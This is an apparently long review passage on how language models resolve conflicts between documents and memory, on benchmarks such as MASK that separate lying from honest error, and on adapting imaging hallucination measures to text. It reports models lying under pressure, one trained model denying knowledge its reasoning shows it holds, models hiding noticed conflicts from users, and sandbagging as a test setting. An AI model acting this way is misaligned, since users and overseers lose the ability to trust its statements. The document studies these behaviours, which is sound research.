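None of the thirteen did well on both clean and wrong contexts. Lack of knowledge does not fully explain the low scores on wrong contexts. When given a wrong context for questions it had answered correctly without any, Qwen was right only 8.2% of the time and wrong 72.4% of the time. Llama was right 12.0% of the time but mostly declined to answer. Models can therefore ignore a correct document, or repeat a false one even when they can answer correctly without it.

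Even an incomplete context can suppress a model's learned knowledge. With a needed fact removed from the context and no false one added, Qwen correctly answered only 66.2% of the questions whose answers it had learned, and declined to answer 31.4%.

Some of the false answers were easy to spot. George Washington, the default substitute, appeared in 101 of the 675 wrong contexts. Qwen's plain reader scored even lower on those than on the others, so the absurdity of the answer did not help it reject the false context.

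### Why a fixed rule scores along a straight line

Many systems use a rule that their designers chose in advance, such as always preferring the document. Let $p$ be the share of contexts that are right where the system is in use. The rule's average score is then

$$S(p) = p\,S(\text{right}) + (1-p)\,S(\text{wrong})$$

The two scores on the right-hand side don't depend on $p$, because the rule handles a given document the same way no matter how common false documents are. Only their weights change, so the graph of $S(p)$ is a straight line.

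Suppose a rule that follows the context scores 70 on right contexts and −60 on wrong ones. If a fraction $p$ of contexts are right, its average score is $130p - 60$, which is zero when $p$ is 60/130, or about 0.46. Below that, declining every question would score better, since declining scores zero. A rule that relies mainly on memory might score 40 on right contexts and −8 on wrong ones, so its average is $48p - 8$.

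| Share of right contexts | Follow the context | Rely on memory | Always decline | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −47.0 | −3.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | −27.5 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 16.0 | 0 | 16.0 |
| 90% | 57.0 | 35.2 | 0 | 57.0 |

The lines for the first two rules cross at about 63%. Someone who knows $p$ can switch rules at the crossings, which gives a curve that bends upwards and never lies below any of the lines. Pham Van and Tran prove that this holds for any set of fixed rules.

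The proof assumes that right contexts are similar across settings, and that wrong contexts are too. This is true by construction in GRACE, because the researchers mixed clean and wrong versions of the same questions. The scores therefore had to fall on straight lines, so the experiment could not have refuted the formula. The experiment did measure how low each line fell at the end where the contexts were wrong. This matters because a rule that scored 90 on right contexts and 80 on wrong ones would also give a straight line, but it would not need to be replaced.

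### Why the size of a disagreement does not settle it

Context-aware decoding (CAD) is one way to make a model rely more on its document. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced it because models often paid too little attention to the context. At each step, the software calculates the model's scores for the next word with the document, $\ell_{ctx}$, and without it, $\ell_{no}$. It then chooses from

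$$(1+\alpha)\,\ell_{ctx} - \alpha\,\ell_{no}$$

Suppose a model learned that a company is based in York, but the document places it in Leeds. With the document, York scores 3 and Leeds 2, so the model would still answer York. Without the document, York scores 5 and Leeds 0. With $\alpha = 1$, the combined scores are $2 \times 3 - 5 = 1$ for York and $2 \times 2 - 0 = 4$ for Leeds, so the model answers Leeds. The calculation is the same whether the company has moved or the document is false, so it can correct an outdated answer or introduce an error.

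A later method, AdaCAD, adjusts $\alpha$ according to how much the word probabilities with and without the document differ. It measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and about 0.69 when they do not overlap. If the model gives Leeds 90% and York 10% with the document, and the reverse without it, the divergence is 0.37. Swapping the two sets gives the same value, so the divergence does not show whether the document or the model's memory is wrong.

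A symmetric divergence could still help show which source is right. If models were usually hesitant when wrong, a large divergence would suggest that the model was right. The proof by Pham Van and Tran therefore also assumes that, when the two sources conflict, the divergence is unrelated to which one is right. Their data support this assumption. When Llama was given false documents, its average $\alpha$ was 0.345 on the 267 questions it could answer without a document and 0.343 on the 266 it got wrong. However, that comparison used only false documents, so a fuller test would include conflicts in which only the document was right.

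On the 267 questions that Llama knew, the wrong contexts had these effects:

| Method | Wrong | Right | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reader | 19.9% | 12.0% | 68.2% |
| CAD | 47.9% | 11.2% | 40.8% |
| AdaCAD | 69.7% | 12.7% | 17.6% |

Both decoding methods produced far fewer refusals and many more wrong answers than the plain reader. The same tendency to answer rather than refuse helped with clean contexts, where AdaCAD was right on 92.8% of questions, compared with 81.1% for the plain reader.

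The extra weight on the document probably does not explain the whole difference. CAD used an $\alpha$ of 1, higher than AdaCAD's can be, but AdaCAD gave more wrong answers. CAD and AdaCAD also used a different prompt from the plain reader, whose prompt told it to reply "INSUFFICIENT" when neither source supported an answer. To isolate the effect of decoding, an evaluator would have to run all three with the same prompt.

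### Telling the system how often contexts are right

Pham Van and Tran propose a system that keeps the two sources apart and lets the user state $p$. It works as follows:

1. The model writes short notes on what it knows about the question and the supplied facts. It does this six times, because a model tends to repeat what it knows and vary what it guesses.
2. A small network estimates how likely each note is to be true, and attaches a phrase such as "I am confident" or "I believe".
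3. The model reads the unedited context and the notes, and reports separately what the context says and what it knows.
4. A second small program, the selector, estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right and adjusts it for $p$. The system gives the best answer if its probability is above one half, and otherwise declines.

The adjustment applies to answers taken from the context. If the selector learned from data in which a share $p_0$ of contexts were right, it multiplies the odds of such an answer by

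$$\frac{p/(1-p)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

In training, 25% of contexts were right, which is odds of 1/3. If a user states that 75% are right, the odds are 3, so the system multiplies the odds of an answer being right by 3 divided by 1/3, or 9. This raises a 30% chance of being right to 79%, so the system gives the answer instead of declining.

On GRACE as a whole, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen and 35.0 with Llama, while the best competing methods scored 29.4 and 27.5. On the 267 questions above, it was right 32.2% of the time and wrong 16.5%. Removing the notes lowered the score with Qwen by 21.7 points, more than any other change the researchers tried.

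The advantage disappears when nearly all contexts are right, because following them is then the best policy. In mixtures of right and wrong contexts, Qwen's lead over the best competitor fell from 25.8 points when a quarter were right to 1.5 points, within the margin of error, when 99% were. The researchers gave the system the true share of right contexts in these tests. A hospital would have to estimate it, perhaps by checking a sample of its documents.

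The system also needs a model with some knowledge of the subject. On a set of housing law questions, where the model's own answers were wrong 60% of the time, the system scored 2.0 with Qwen, compared with 11.4 for the plain reader.

On ClashEval, where 89% of the documents contained an altered answer, the system with Llama beat CAD by 15.7 points and AdaCAD by 21.3, but still scored −29.1. GenRead scored −9.5 by ignoring the documents and often declining to answer, and declining every question would have scored 0. The selector was trained on database facts and was overconfident on ordinary text, where it gave answers an average probability of 49% but only 18% were right.

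### When an image conflicts with memory

Models that accept images often make the opposite error and report what is usually true instead of what the picture shows. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, altered pictures, for example by removing an expected part of an object or changing the number of wings. GPT-5 answered 78.3% of questions correctly on the original images and 46.7% on the altered ones. In 51.3% of its responses to the altered images, it gave the answer that would normally be true.

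In one part of the test, the researchers replaced the tumour region in one type of brain MRI scan with the same region from another type, so its contrast no longer matched the surrounding tissue. The models had to notice the mismatch, which tests visual attention rather than diagnosis.

The prompts stated what is usually true before asking the question, so the error rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. Showing the altered region cropped or enlarged raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by up to 11.8 points and GPT-5's by 4.5, but most of the open models improved little or got worse.

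The information may reach the model and still not affect its answer. In an earlier study, *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), a simple classifier using the output of the models' image-processing stage counted legs with about 95% accuracy, while the full models often failed at the same task. False documents often override memory and altered pictures often do not, possibly because a false document states the wrong answer in words, whereas a model has to work out the answer from a picture.

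### What makes a model favour memory or context

A model is less likely to follow a false statement if it has already given its own answer. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed a false statement 97.6% to 99.1% of the time when it came just before the question. When the models had answered first, the rate fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. But the prompt in that test also contained the words "New source disagrees", so the warning may have caused part of the drop.

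In that second test, models followed false statements about famous subjects less often than those about obscure ones. Llama 4 Maverick followed 84.6% of the false statements about the least-known subjects and 53.8% of those about the best-known. Instructions had a larger effect. The five models nearly always followed the false statement when told to answer only from the document, but did so between 6% and 71% of the time when told to use their own knowledge.

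Differences in document quality may help explain why early studies disagreed. Swapping a single name can make a passage incoherent, which makes the model less likely to give the passage's answer. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) replaced a one-sentence false claim with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens (words or parts of words). This raised the probability of the document's answer in all 31 models they tested.

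They also found that larger models tended to rely more on memory, though the size of the effect varied between model families. The wording of the question could matter more than the choice of model. For Qwen3-14B, switching between an ordinary question and an unfinished sentence that began "Of course" changed the use of memory by up to 95 percentage points. A result from a single prompt is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves in general.

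The wording of the false claim also matters. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* compared 19 ways of expressing the same claim across 18 models. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" and appeals to authority were among the most persuasive, while hedged statements and statements about what someone else believes were among the least persuasive. Instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests, generally followed the context less than base models. Fouilhé and colleagues found no such consistent effect, as further training made the Qwen3 models rely less on memory but made one version of Ministral-3 rely on it more.

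Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, studied how the authority of a prompt affects a model's internal activity. Qwen2.5-7B followed the context 90% of the time when prompts stated a false colour as definite, as in "The grass is definitely purple", and 14% when they called it an unverified rumour. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity that differed between the two kinds of prompt. Swapping only that pattern between matched prompts reproduced 68% of the effect in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo. But a pattern learned from questions about colours accounted for only 9% of the effect on questions about materials, while one learned from the materials questions accounted for 57%, so there may be no single setting that a developer could adjust to control how much a model relies on the context.

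Memory can also affect answers when nothing in the document contradicts it. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) rewrote Wikipedia passages with invented names, dates and numbers but kept the structure and questions the same. All nine models did worse on the invented versions when a question required reasoning and its answer changed with the names. They rarely gave the answer from the original passage, so recall does not explain most of the errors. Familiar material seems to make reasoning easier. An evaluator who sees accuracy drop after altering a document should therefore check whether the wrong answers match the original before attributing the drop to recall.

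### Whether the answer mentions the conflict

A model that follows a false document does less harm if it also warns the user. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested whether five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, give such warnings. They used only questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document. On multiple-choice questions, the models usually adopted the false answer, and they pointed out the conflict in only about a third of responses.

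In most of these errors, the model repeated the document without mentioning any conflict. Less often, it noted the conflict and gave the false answer anyway. In a second test, with tasks such as drafting a leaflet, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible. Users are least likely to notice the plausible errors on their own. The models also occasionally reported a conflict in the control documents, which contained the correct answer.

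On the multiple-choice questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open models noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in their explanations to the user. Many chat products hide the reasoning by default, so a user could get the false answer without learning that the model had noted a problem with it.

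## Distinguishing dishonesty from error

To tell dishonesty from error, an evaluator has to measure what a model believes as well as what it states. In ClashEval, for example, GPT-4o gave a drug's maximum dose as 20 mg instead of 30 mg. This was an honest mistake if the model believed the dose was 20 mg, but dishonest if it believed the dose was 30 mg. A correct answer can also be dishonest, if the model believes it is wrong.

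### Comparing a belief with a statement

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that someone accept it as true. Inaccuracy is believing something false. Their 1,500 examples each concern a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test works as follows:

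1. Ask the model about the proposition three times under a neutral prompt. For yes-or-no propositions, also ask two related questions.
2. If the answers agree, treat them as the model's belief. If they don't, record that it has no belief.
3. In a separate conversation, put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to state something false.
4. Use another language model to extract the position each response takes. Then compare the statement with the belief, and the belief with the truth.

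About 27% of the examples have no belief questions because the prompt supplies the facts, and the benchmark assumes that the model believes them. In one, the model plays a press officer for a drug company that has recalled a painkiller over possible contamination, and the officer's manager wants the officer to talk about a packaging defect instead.

A response that avoids taking a position counts as evasive. The honesty score is 100% minus the percentage of lies, so evasion and missing beliefs both raise it. The table shows four of the models tested. The fifth column, calculated from the published figures, gives lies as a share of the cases in which the model had a belief and made a clear statement.

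| Model | Honest | Lie | Evasive or no belief | Lies among clear cases | Accuracy of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 36% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 67% | 78.6% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 82% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 49% | 23.0% |

Among the ten leading models that Ren and colleagues highlight, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often and Grok 2 most often. The tiny Llama model lied less often than any of them, but only because it rarely had both a consistent belief and a clear position. When it had both, it contradicted itself about half the time, roughly what random answers to yes-or-no questions would produce.

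This affects the paper's best-known result. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). Leaving out the cases without a belief weakened the correlation with honesty, but it remained negative. Larger models therefore lied more under pressure, though the −0.60 correlation overstates the trend.

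Two checks support the labels. Hand labels for 150 examples matched the automated result 86.4% of the time. The researchers also removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statement had been true. Its replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the clear cases.

Newer models have much better scores. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, the best scores are about 96, and Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning scores 95.3. A score of 96 means that the model lied in 4% of cases. The other 96% includes responses that are evasive or lack a belief, which make up 25% to 35% of all responses. In June 2026, a researcher previewed results for seven newer models in *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*. Most fitted the old trend, but two were much more honest than it predicts and were also among the most accurate, so a capable model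 need not have a high lie rate.

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 12 settings, including flattery and deliberate underperformance, and collected about 200,000 labelled responses. Larger models generally lied less in these settings, although GPT-OSS-120B lied more often (41.7%) than GPT-OSS-20B (25.6%). When GPT-5 reviewed the labels with full information about each case, about a quarter of them changed. Differences of a few points between models could therefore come from the labelling.

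### Four combinations of belief and statement

Suppose the correct dose is 30 mg. A model's belief about the dose can be true or false, and its statement can match that belief or contradict it.

| Belief | Statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mg | 30 mg | Honest and correct |
| 30 mg | 20 mg | Dishonest and wrong |
| 20 mg | 20 mg | Honest but wrong |
| 20 mg | 30 mg | Dishonest but correct by accident |

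If the correct answer is 30 mg, a model that believes the answer is 20 mg but states 30 mg passes a test of correctness and fails a test of honesty. A model that sincerely states 20 mg gets the opposite results.

A confabulation learned in training can be an honest error. If the model learned the wrong dose and gives it every time, its statement matches its belief. But many confabulations have no settled belief behind them. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "confabulation" for answers that a model gives without enough knowledge and that often contradict each other when the question is repeated. If a model answers 20 mg, then 25 mg, then 40 mg, the case fits none of the four rows. MASK would record no belief and count the case as not lying.

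Some tests leave out honest errors. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) samples five answers from the model in its ordinary assistant role to establish a "default belief", and discards questions that the model gets wrong. This makes lies easier to label, but the test cannot show whether a lie detector would mistake a sincere false belief for a lie.

### Whether a confabulation can be dishonest

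One position is that a sincere false belief is only an error, because lying requires a statement to differ from what the speaker believes. When a model repeats something false that it has learned, there is no such difference. On this view, the remedy is to improve the model's knowledge or have it abstain more readily.

The other position is that a confabulation often includes a false claim about its source. "The X-ray shows a fracture" contains two claims, that the bone is broken and that the model detected the break in the X-ray. If the model received no image, as in the Mirage tests, the second claim is false even if the bone is broken.

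A correct guess with a false source can still do harm. Suppose 70% of patients with a certain history have a fracture, and a model without the image reports a fracture for all of them. It is right 70% of the time. A doctor who thinks the model read the X-ray, and that such readings are right for 90% of patients with a fracture and 90% of those without, would calculate

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.9}{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1} \approx 0.95$$

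The true probability is still 70%, because the model added nothing to the history. The doctor has counted the same evidence twice.

The two positions are compatible if an evaluator scores the claims separately. The claim about the bone may be a sincere guess, while the claim about the X-ray is dishonest only if the model believes it received no image. An evaluator could test this by applying MASK's comparison to the source. Using copies of the same conversation, all without the image, the evaluator would ask in one how many images are attached and in another for a diagnosis. A model that reliably answers "none" but describes an X-ray when asked for a diagnosis contradicts its apparent belief, whereas a model that reliably reports an image has made an error. The test is imperfect because asking about attachments may lead the model to detect a missing image that it would otherwise have overlooked.

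Hopkins and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with explanations. They used examples to teach models that a star marks the correct option, then put the star on a wrong one. When asked how best to record measurements of fish, a model switched from "a chart" to the starred "a graph" and justified this by the need to compare quantities, without mentioning the star. They labelled such explanations lies about how the model reached its answer. But they also suggest that the process that writes the explanation may have no access to the cause of the choice, in which case the model is confabulating a reason, not concealing one. They did not test which account is correct.

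### How grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace many confabulations to two stages of development. In the first, a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out the ones it has not learned. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplified assumptions, the error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a model should get at least about 20% wrong after this stage.

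Later training could teach the model to abstain, but most tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined mark each answer as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the remaining 40, one abstains and the other guesses, getting 10 right. The model that guesses scores higher, 70 to 60, even though it also gives 30 false answers.

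The researchers propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. For a model whose answer has a probability $c$ of being right, the expected score from answering is

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score is positive only when $c$ exceeds $t$. At $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points and the expected score is $4c - 3$. Answering gains 0.2 points on average at 80% confidence and loses 0.2 at 70%. In the example above, the guesser would score $70 - 30 \times 3 = -20$, and the model that abstained would still score 60. The 2025 preprint gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, which would make answering worthwhile above 67%. GRACE's rule of subtracting one point per wrong answer corresponds to a threshold of 50%.

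The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tests the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 factual questions. As a simple remedy for guessing, each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, the remedy reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the remedy was adjusted to choose the better answer if errors carried no penalty. This version raised the score at every penalty. Without it, all four models scored below zero when each error lost 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering.

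*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for "I don't know" during training substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

These scoring rules discourage models from presenting weak guesses as answers, but they do not measure honesty. A model that pretends not to know an answer gets the same zero as one that sincerely abstains. Conversely, a model that guesses because the instructions ask for its best guess has not misled anyone about its confidence.

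### Confident falsehoods from limited memory

Penalties can only remove errors to which the model assigns less confidence than it assigns to facts. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) proves that a model with limited memory minimizes a standard measure of prediction error by assigning some falsehoods as much confidence as facts.

They consider facts without any pattern, such as phone numbers, scattered among a vast number of plausible false statements. The model has to give each statement a probability of being true. With too little memory to store every fact exactly, it might seem best to forget some facts or to be unsure about many statements. The theorem shows that the best strategy is to give every fact the same high confidence, give most false statements a confidence of zero, and give a fraction $q$ of false statements the same confidence as the facts.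 The memory needed is

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{q} \text{ bits per fact}$$

With 10 bits per fact, $q$ is 1/1,024. If there are 1,000 facts among 10 million plausible statements, the model cannot distinguish about 9,800 false statements from facts. Each extra bit per fact halves this number. A confidence threshold doesn't help, because any threshold that rejects these false statements also rejects every fact.

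Experimental results came close to this prediction. Guo and Li trained small networks to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters, and the networks gave some strings outside the list the same high confidence as those on it. They found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen3.5-2B on 10,000 book numbers or random identification numbers.

OpenAI's summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues, *Why language models hallucinate*, states that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. This is compatible with the theorem, but when the possible falsehoods vastly outnumber the facts, a model with limited memory would have to decline to answer nearly everything to avoid falsehoods. The theorem does not cover facts that a model can infer from a pattern or look up in a document. Guo and Li give the second exception as a reason why retrieval helps.

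An honesty test would have difficulty distinguishing such falsehoods from knowledge. A model might repeat one consistently under neutral prompts, and MASK would then correctly record it as a false belief. Having the model abstain when two of its answers disagree would not catch the falsehood either, because the answers would agree.

### Objections to inferring belief from repeated answers

A model can give the same answer several times by chance. Suppose it answers a yes-or-no question "yes" 80% of the time, whatever the prompt. Three answers to neutral prompts will agree in 52% of trials. In 21% of those trials, a fourth answer, given under pressure, will contradict the first three, and an evaluator would record a lie even though the pressure had no effect. MASK's two related questions reduce this risk. Evaluators can also replace the pressure prompt with another neutral one and measure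 how many "lies" remain. Hopkins and colleagues found that many of their original labels for flattery probably reflected random changes of this kind.

Pressure may also change the belief itself. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that when a model in an assigned role contradicts its neutral answer, it may be lying, have adopted a different belief, or be acting a part without meaning to deceive. MASK excludes prompts that offer new evidence for the false claim, but a role can have an effect without offering any. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), researchers asked models how likely their own responses were to be true, first in the original conversation and then in a fresh one without the assigned role. For responses flagged as deceptive, the estimates generally stayed low. But for some of Qwen's other responses, given under instructions to state falsehoods,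 average estimates rose from 0.06–0.57 in the original conversation to 0.47–0.94 in the fresh one.

Some of MASK's scenarios ask the model to write disinformation or continue a misleading draft. A false article doesn't deceive the user who requested it, though it might deceive its readers. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) therefore treats such requests as a matter of harmlessness rather than honesty towards the user. The benchmark also misses some deception. In a discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, one of its developers acknowledges that it counts lies of omission as evasion, even though they can mislead a user.

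A more basic objection is that a consistent answer may be only a habit. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) notes that a model trained to claim that the sky is green might sincerely believe it, or might have learned the reply without any sense that it is false. For stronger evidence, the researchers checked whether models used a belief in other tasks. They trained one model to treat every user as female, and it chose feminine forms when translating a user's sentence into French. When asked directly, it denied having any information about the user's gender, although it wrote in its reasoning that it knew.

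This is better evidence than repeated answers, but it is circular. Researchers need a way to detect a hidden belief before they can confirm it, so their tests include only lies that some method can already detect. Cooney and colleagues confirmed beliefs from the models' written reasoning. A detector that read this reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because of how they had chosen the models. Three detectors that did not read it had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies induced by prompts, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models, where 0.50 is chance. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

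## Which imaging measures work on language models

Each imaging measure depends on something that comes with a scanner, such as a forward model or a reference scan. Documents given to a language model rarely come with an equivalent, so most of the measures must change to work on text.

| Imaging measure | What it needs | Counterpart for text | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Forward model and noise bound | Check whether the source supports the answer | Well, but someone has to judge, and the source may be false |
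| Null-space split | Linear forward model and true image | Compare answers with and without the context | As an experiment on many questions, not as a map of one answer |
| Feasible-set diameter | Forward model and realistic objects | List the answers that the source permits | Only when the possible answers are known in advance |
| Stability | A way to measure the size of a change | Reword the prompt or add irrelevant text | Well, if the test also includes changes that matter |
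| Patch comparison | Reference scan | Check each claim separately | Well, but omissions need their own check |
| Spread across samples | Method with varying outputs | Semantic entropy | Partly, because it misses repeated errors |
| Reader study | Readers and an independent standard of truth | The same | Almost unchanged |

### Consistency and support

To test consistency, imaging software simulates the measurements a reconstruction would produce. Nobody can do this for text, because the same broken wrist could be described in a one-line note or a ten-page report. An evaluator has to compare the answer with the document directly, usually with a person or another language model as the judge.

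The comparison can be lenient or strict. Suppose a report describes a broken bone in a patient's left wrist, and a model answers that the patient broke the left scaphoid, a small wrist bone. The answer passes a lenient test because it is consistent with the report, just as (8, 2) is consistent with a reading of 10, but it fails a strict test because the report does not support it.

In imaging, the strict test would allow only statements that are true of every feasible object, such as "the two pixels add up to 10". No single image could pass, because an image must give every pixel a value. A language model can answer "a bone in the left wrist" without naming the bone. Evaluators can therefore hold text to a higher standard than images.

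Even a strict test cannot show that an answer is true, because a model that repeats the false answer in one of GRACE's wrong contexts would pass.

### Answers with and without the context

Hallucination maps rely on every image being the sum of a measured part and a null-space part, but a language model's answers can't be split this way. If a model answers "York" without a document and "Leeds" with one, subtracting the first answer from the second is meaningless.

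Subtraction does work on the scores behind the answers. In the earlier example of context-aware decoding, York led Leeds by 5 points without the document and by 1 point with it. The document therefore moved the scores 4 points towards Leeds, although the answer was still York. If the model followed Bayes' rule, a shift of 4 would mean the document was about 55 times as probable with the company in Leeds as with it in York. But the same document could produce a different shift with another prompt.

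Memory can also change how well a model uses a document, as MemoReason showed by replacing familiar names with invented ones. The effects of memory and context then depend on each other, so an evaluator cannot measure them separately and add them up. An evaluator can still use the experiment from imaging, which here means withholding or altering the document for many questions. This shows how often memory determines the answer, but not which words in a particular answer came from memory.

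### How many answers a source permits

If a medical record states that a patient takes "aspirin or ibuprofen", two answers are feasible. Most questions have many more. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) assumes a set of acceptable outputs for every input, but notes that we will never know all of these sets completely. The distance between answers is also hard to define, because the difference between aspirin and ibuprofen may matter little unless the patient is allergic to one of them.

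An evaluator can avoid part of this problem by creating the ambiguity. GRACE creates broken contexts by removing a fact that the answer requires, so the evaluator knows that the context is no longer enough to answer the question.

The main imaging result about feasible sets is that a method that returns one image must be wrong by at least half the set's diameter for some patient. A language model can avoid this error when a source fits two drugs by answering "aspirin or ibuprofen". Similarly, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* accepts, as an answer about the continuum hypothesis, the statement that the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor disprove it. If a model names one drug as a fact, the error therefore comes from the model or from instructions that required a single answer, not from the ambiguity of the source.

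### Rewording the evidence

Imaging researchers test stability by changing the measurements slightly and recording how much the image changes. Text has no natural unit for the size of a change. Adding the single word "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it.

Evaluators therefore choose edits by their meaning. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) describes a test built from 250 questions in ReClor, a benchmark of logical reasoning. Of 746 candidate edits, 702 passed an AI check of their meaning. These were 239 paraphrases, 214 grammatical restructurings and 249 irrelevant insertions. If such a check lets through an edit that changes the correct answer, the test will count a correct response as unstable.

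The position of the evidence in a prompt can matter more than the wording, so a test that uses only paraphrases can miss this effect. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gave two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o mini, short descriptions of a financial market and recorded the probabilities they assigned to the possible answers. The rewording test used 24 scenarios, each measured twice. After a paraphrase, the results stayed within a preset margin in 93.8% of cases for the first model and 100% for the second. Moving the evidence from after the answer definitions to before them lowered these figures to 70.8% and 81.3%.

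Statistical calibration can hide the same weakness. *Foundations of Stochastic Lexical Calculus* (2026) reports that two equivalent prompts could give very different probabilities before calibration, and warns against reporting only the calibrated result.

A model that gave the same answer to every question would pass any stability test, as would the reconstruction method that always returns (7, 3). Dixon therefore also contradicted part of the evidence in 12 scenarios. One model's estimates moved in the right direction in 95.8% of cases and the other's in 100%, while an irrelevant sentence moved them only slightly on average. An evaluator needs both edits that should change the answer and edits that should not.

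### Semantic entropy and repeated errors

Generative reconstruction methods can produce many images from one scan, and researchers often treat the pixels that vary most across these images as the least reliable. Iagaru and colleagues warn that if the images are unrealistic, these reliability estimates may be wrong and make a hallucination look like a high-confidence feature.

The counterpart for text is semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023. Software asks a question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates

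$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, so "30 mg" and "thirty milligrams" count as one. If a model answers a dosing question ten times, giving 30 mg five times, 20 mg three times and 40 mg twice, the entropy is 1.03. If all ten answers are 30 mg, the entropy is zero, whether or not 30 mg is correct.

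*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether semantic entropy could separate errors from correct answers, using four models and two sets of factual questions. It classed an error as self-consistent if a model's most likely answer and 15 random samples all had the same wrong meaning. The AUC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between samples and 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors.

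The poor result follows largely from the definition, because a self-consistent error has an entropy of zero and no correct answer can have less. The effect of model size is more informative. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller models, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Semantic entropy would therefore catch a smaller share of errors as models grow.

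Comparing different models may help detect self-consistent errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made such an error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore trained one classifier on the internal activity of the model that answered and another on the activity of a second model reading the answer. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, adding the second classifier raised the AUC for self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. The same reasoning applies to the false structures that Bhadra and colleagues found with only one of three reconstruction methods.

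Uncertainty in a model's answers can also differ from uncertainty in the evidence. Dixon's market scenarios had known correct probabilities, which showed how uncertain a reader of the evidence should be. The entropy of the models' raw answer probabilities had almost no correlation with this correct level of uncertainty (−0.001), but after calibration the correlation was 0.74. Without calibration, a model's uncertainty may therefore be a poor guide to whether its source is ambiguous.

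### Separate claims and human readers

sFRC compares small patches so that a large area of correct anatomy cannot hide a local error. Checking an answer claim by claim does the same for text. A hospital discharge summary with 20 claims and one wrong dose is 95% accurate, but the wrong dose could still harm the patient.

A patch has the same position in both images, but a claim that the model left out appears nowhere in the answer, so the evaluator also has to list the important claims in the source and look for each one. Splitting the text can hide errors too, because "The doctor doubled the dose" may be true of one drug but false of the drug named in the previous sentence.

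Reader studies need the fewest changes because they don't depend on a forward model. Readers can first make a decision from the model's answer alone, then see the source and mark what the answer added, changed or omitted. A separate panel should decide what is true, since the source may be wrong.

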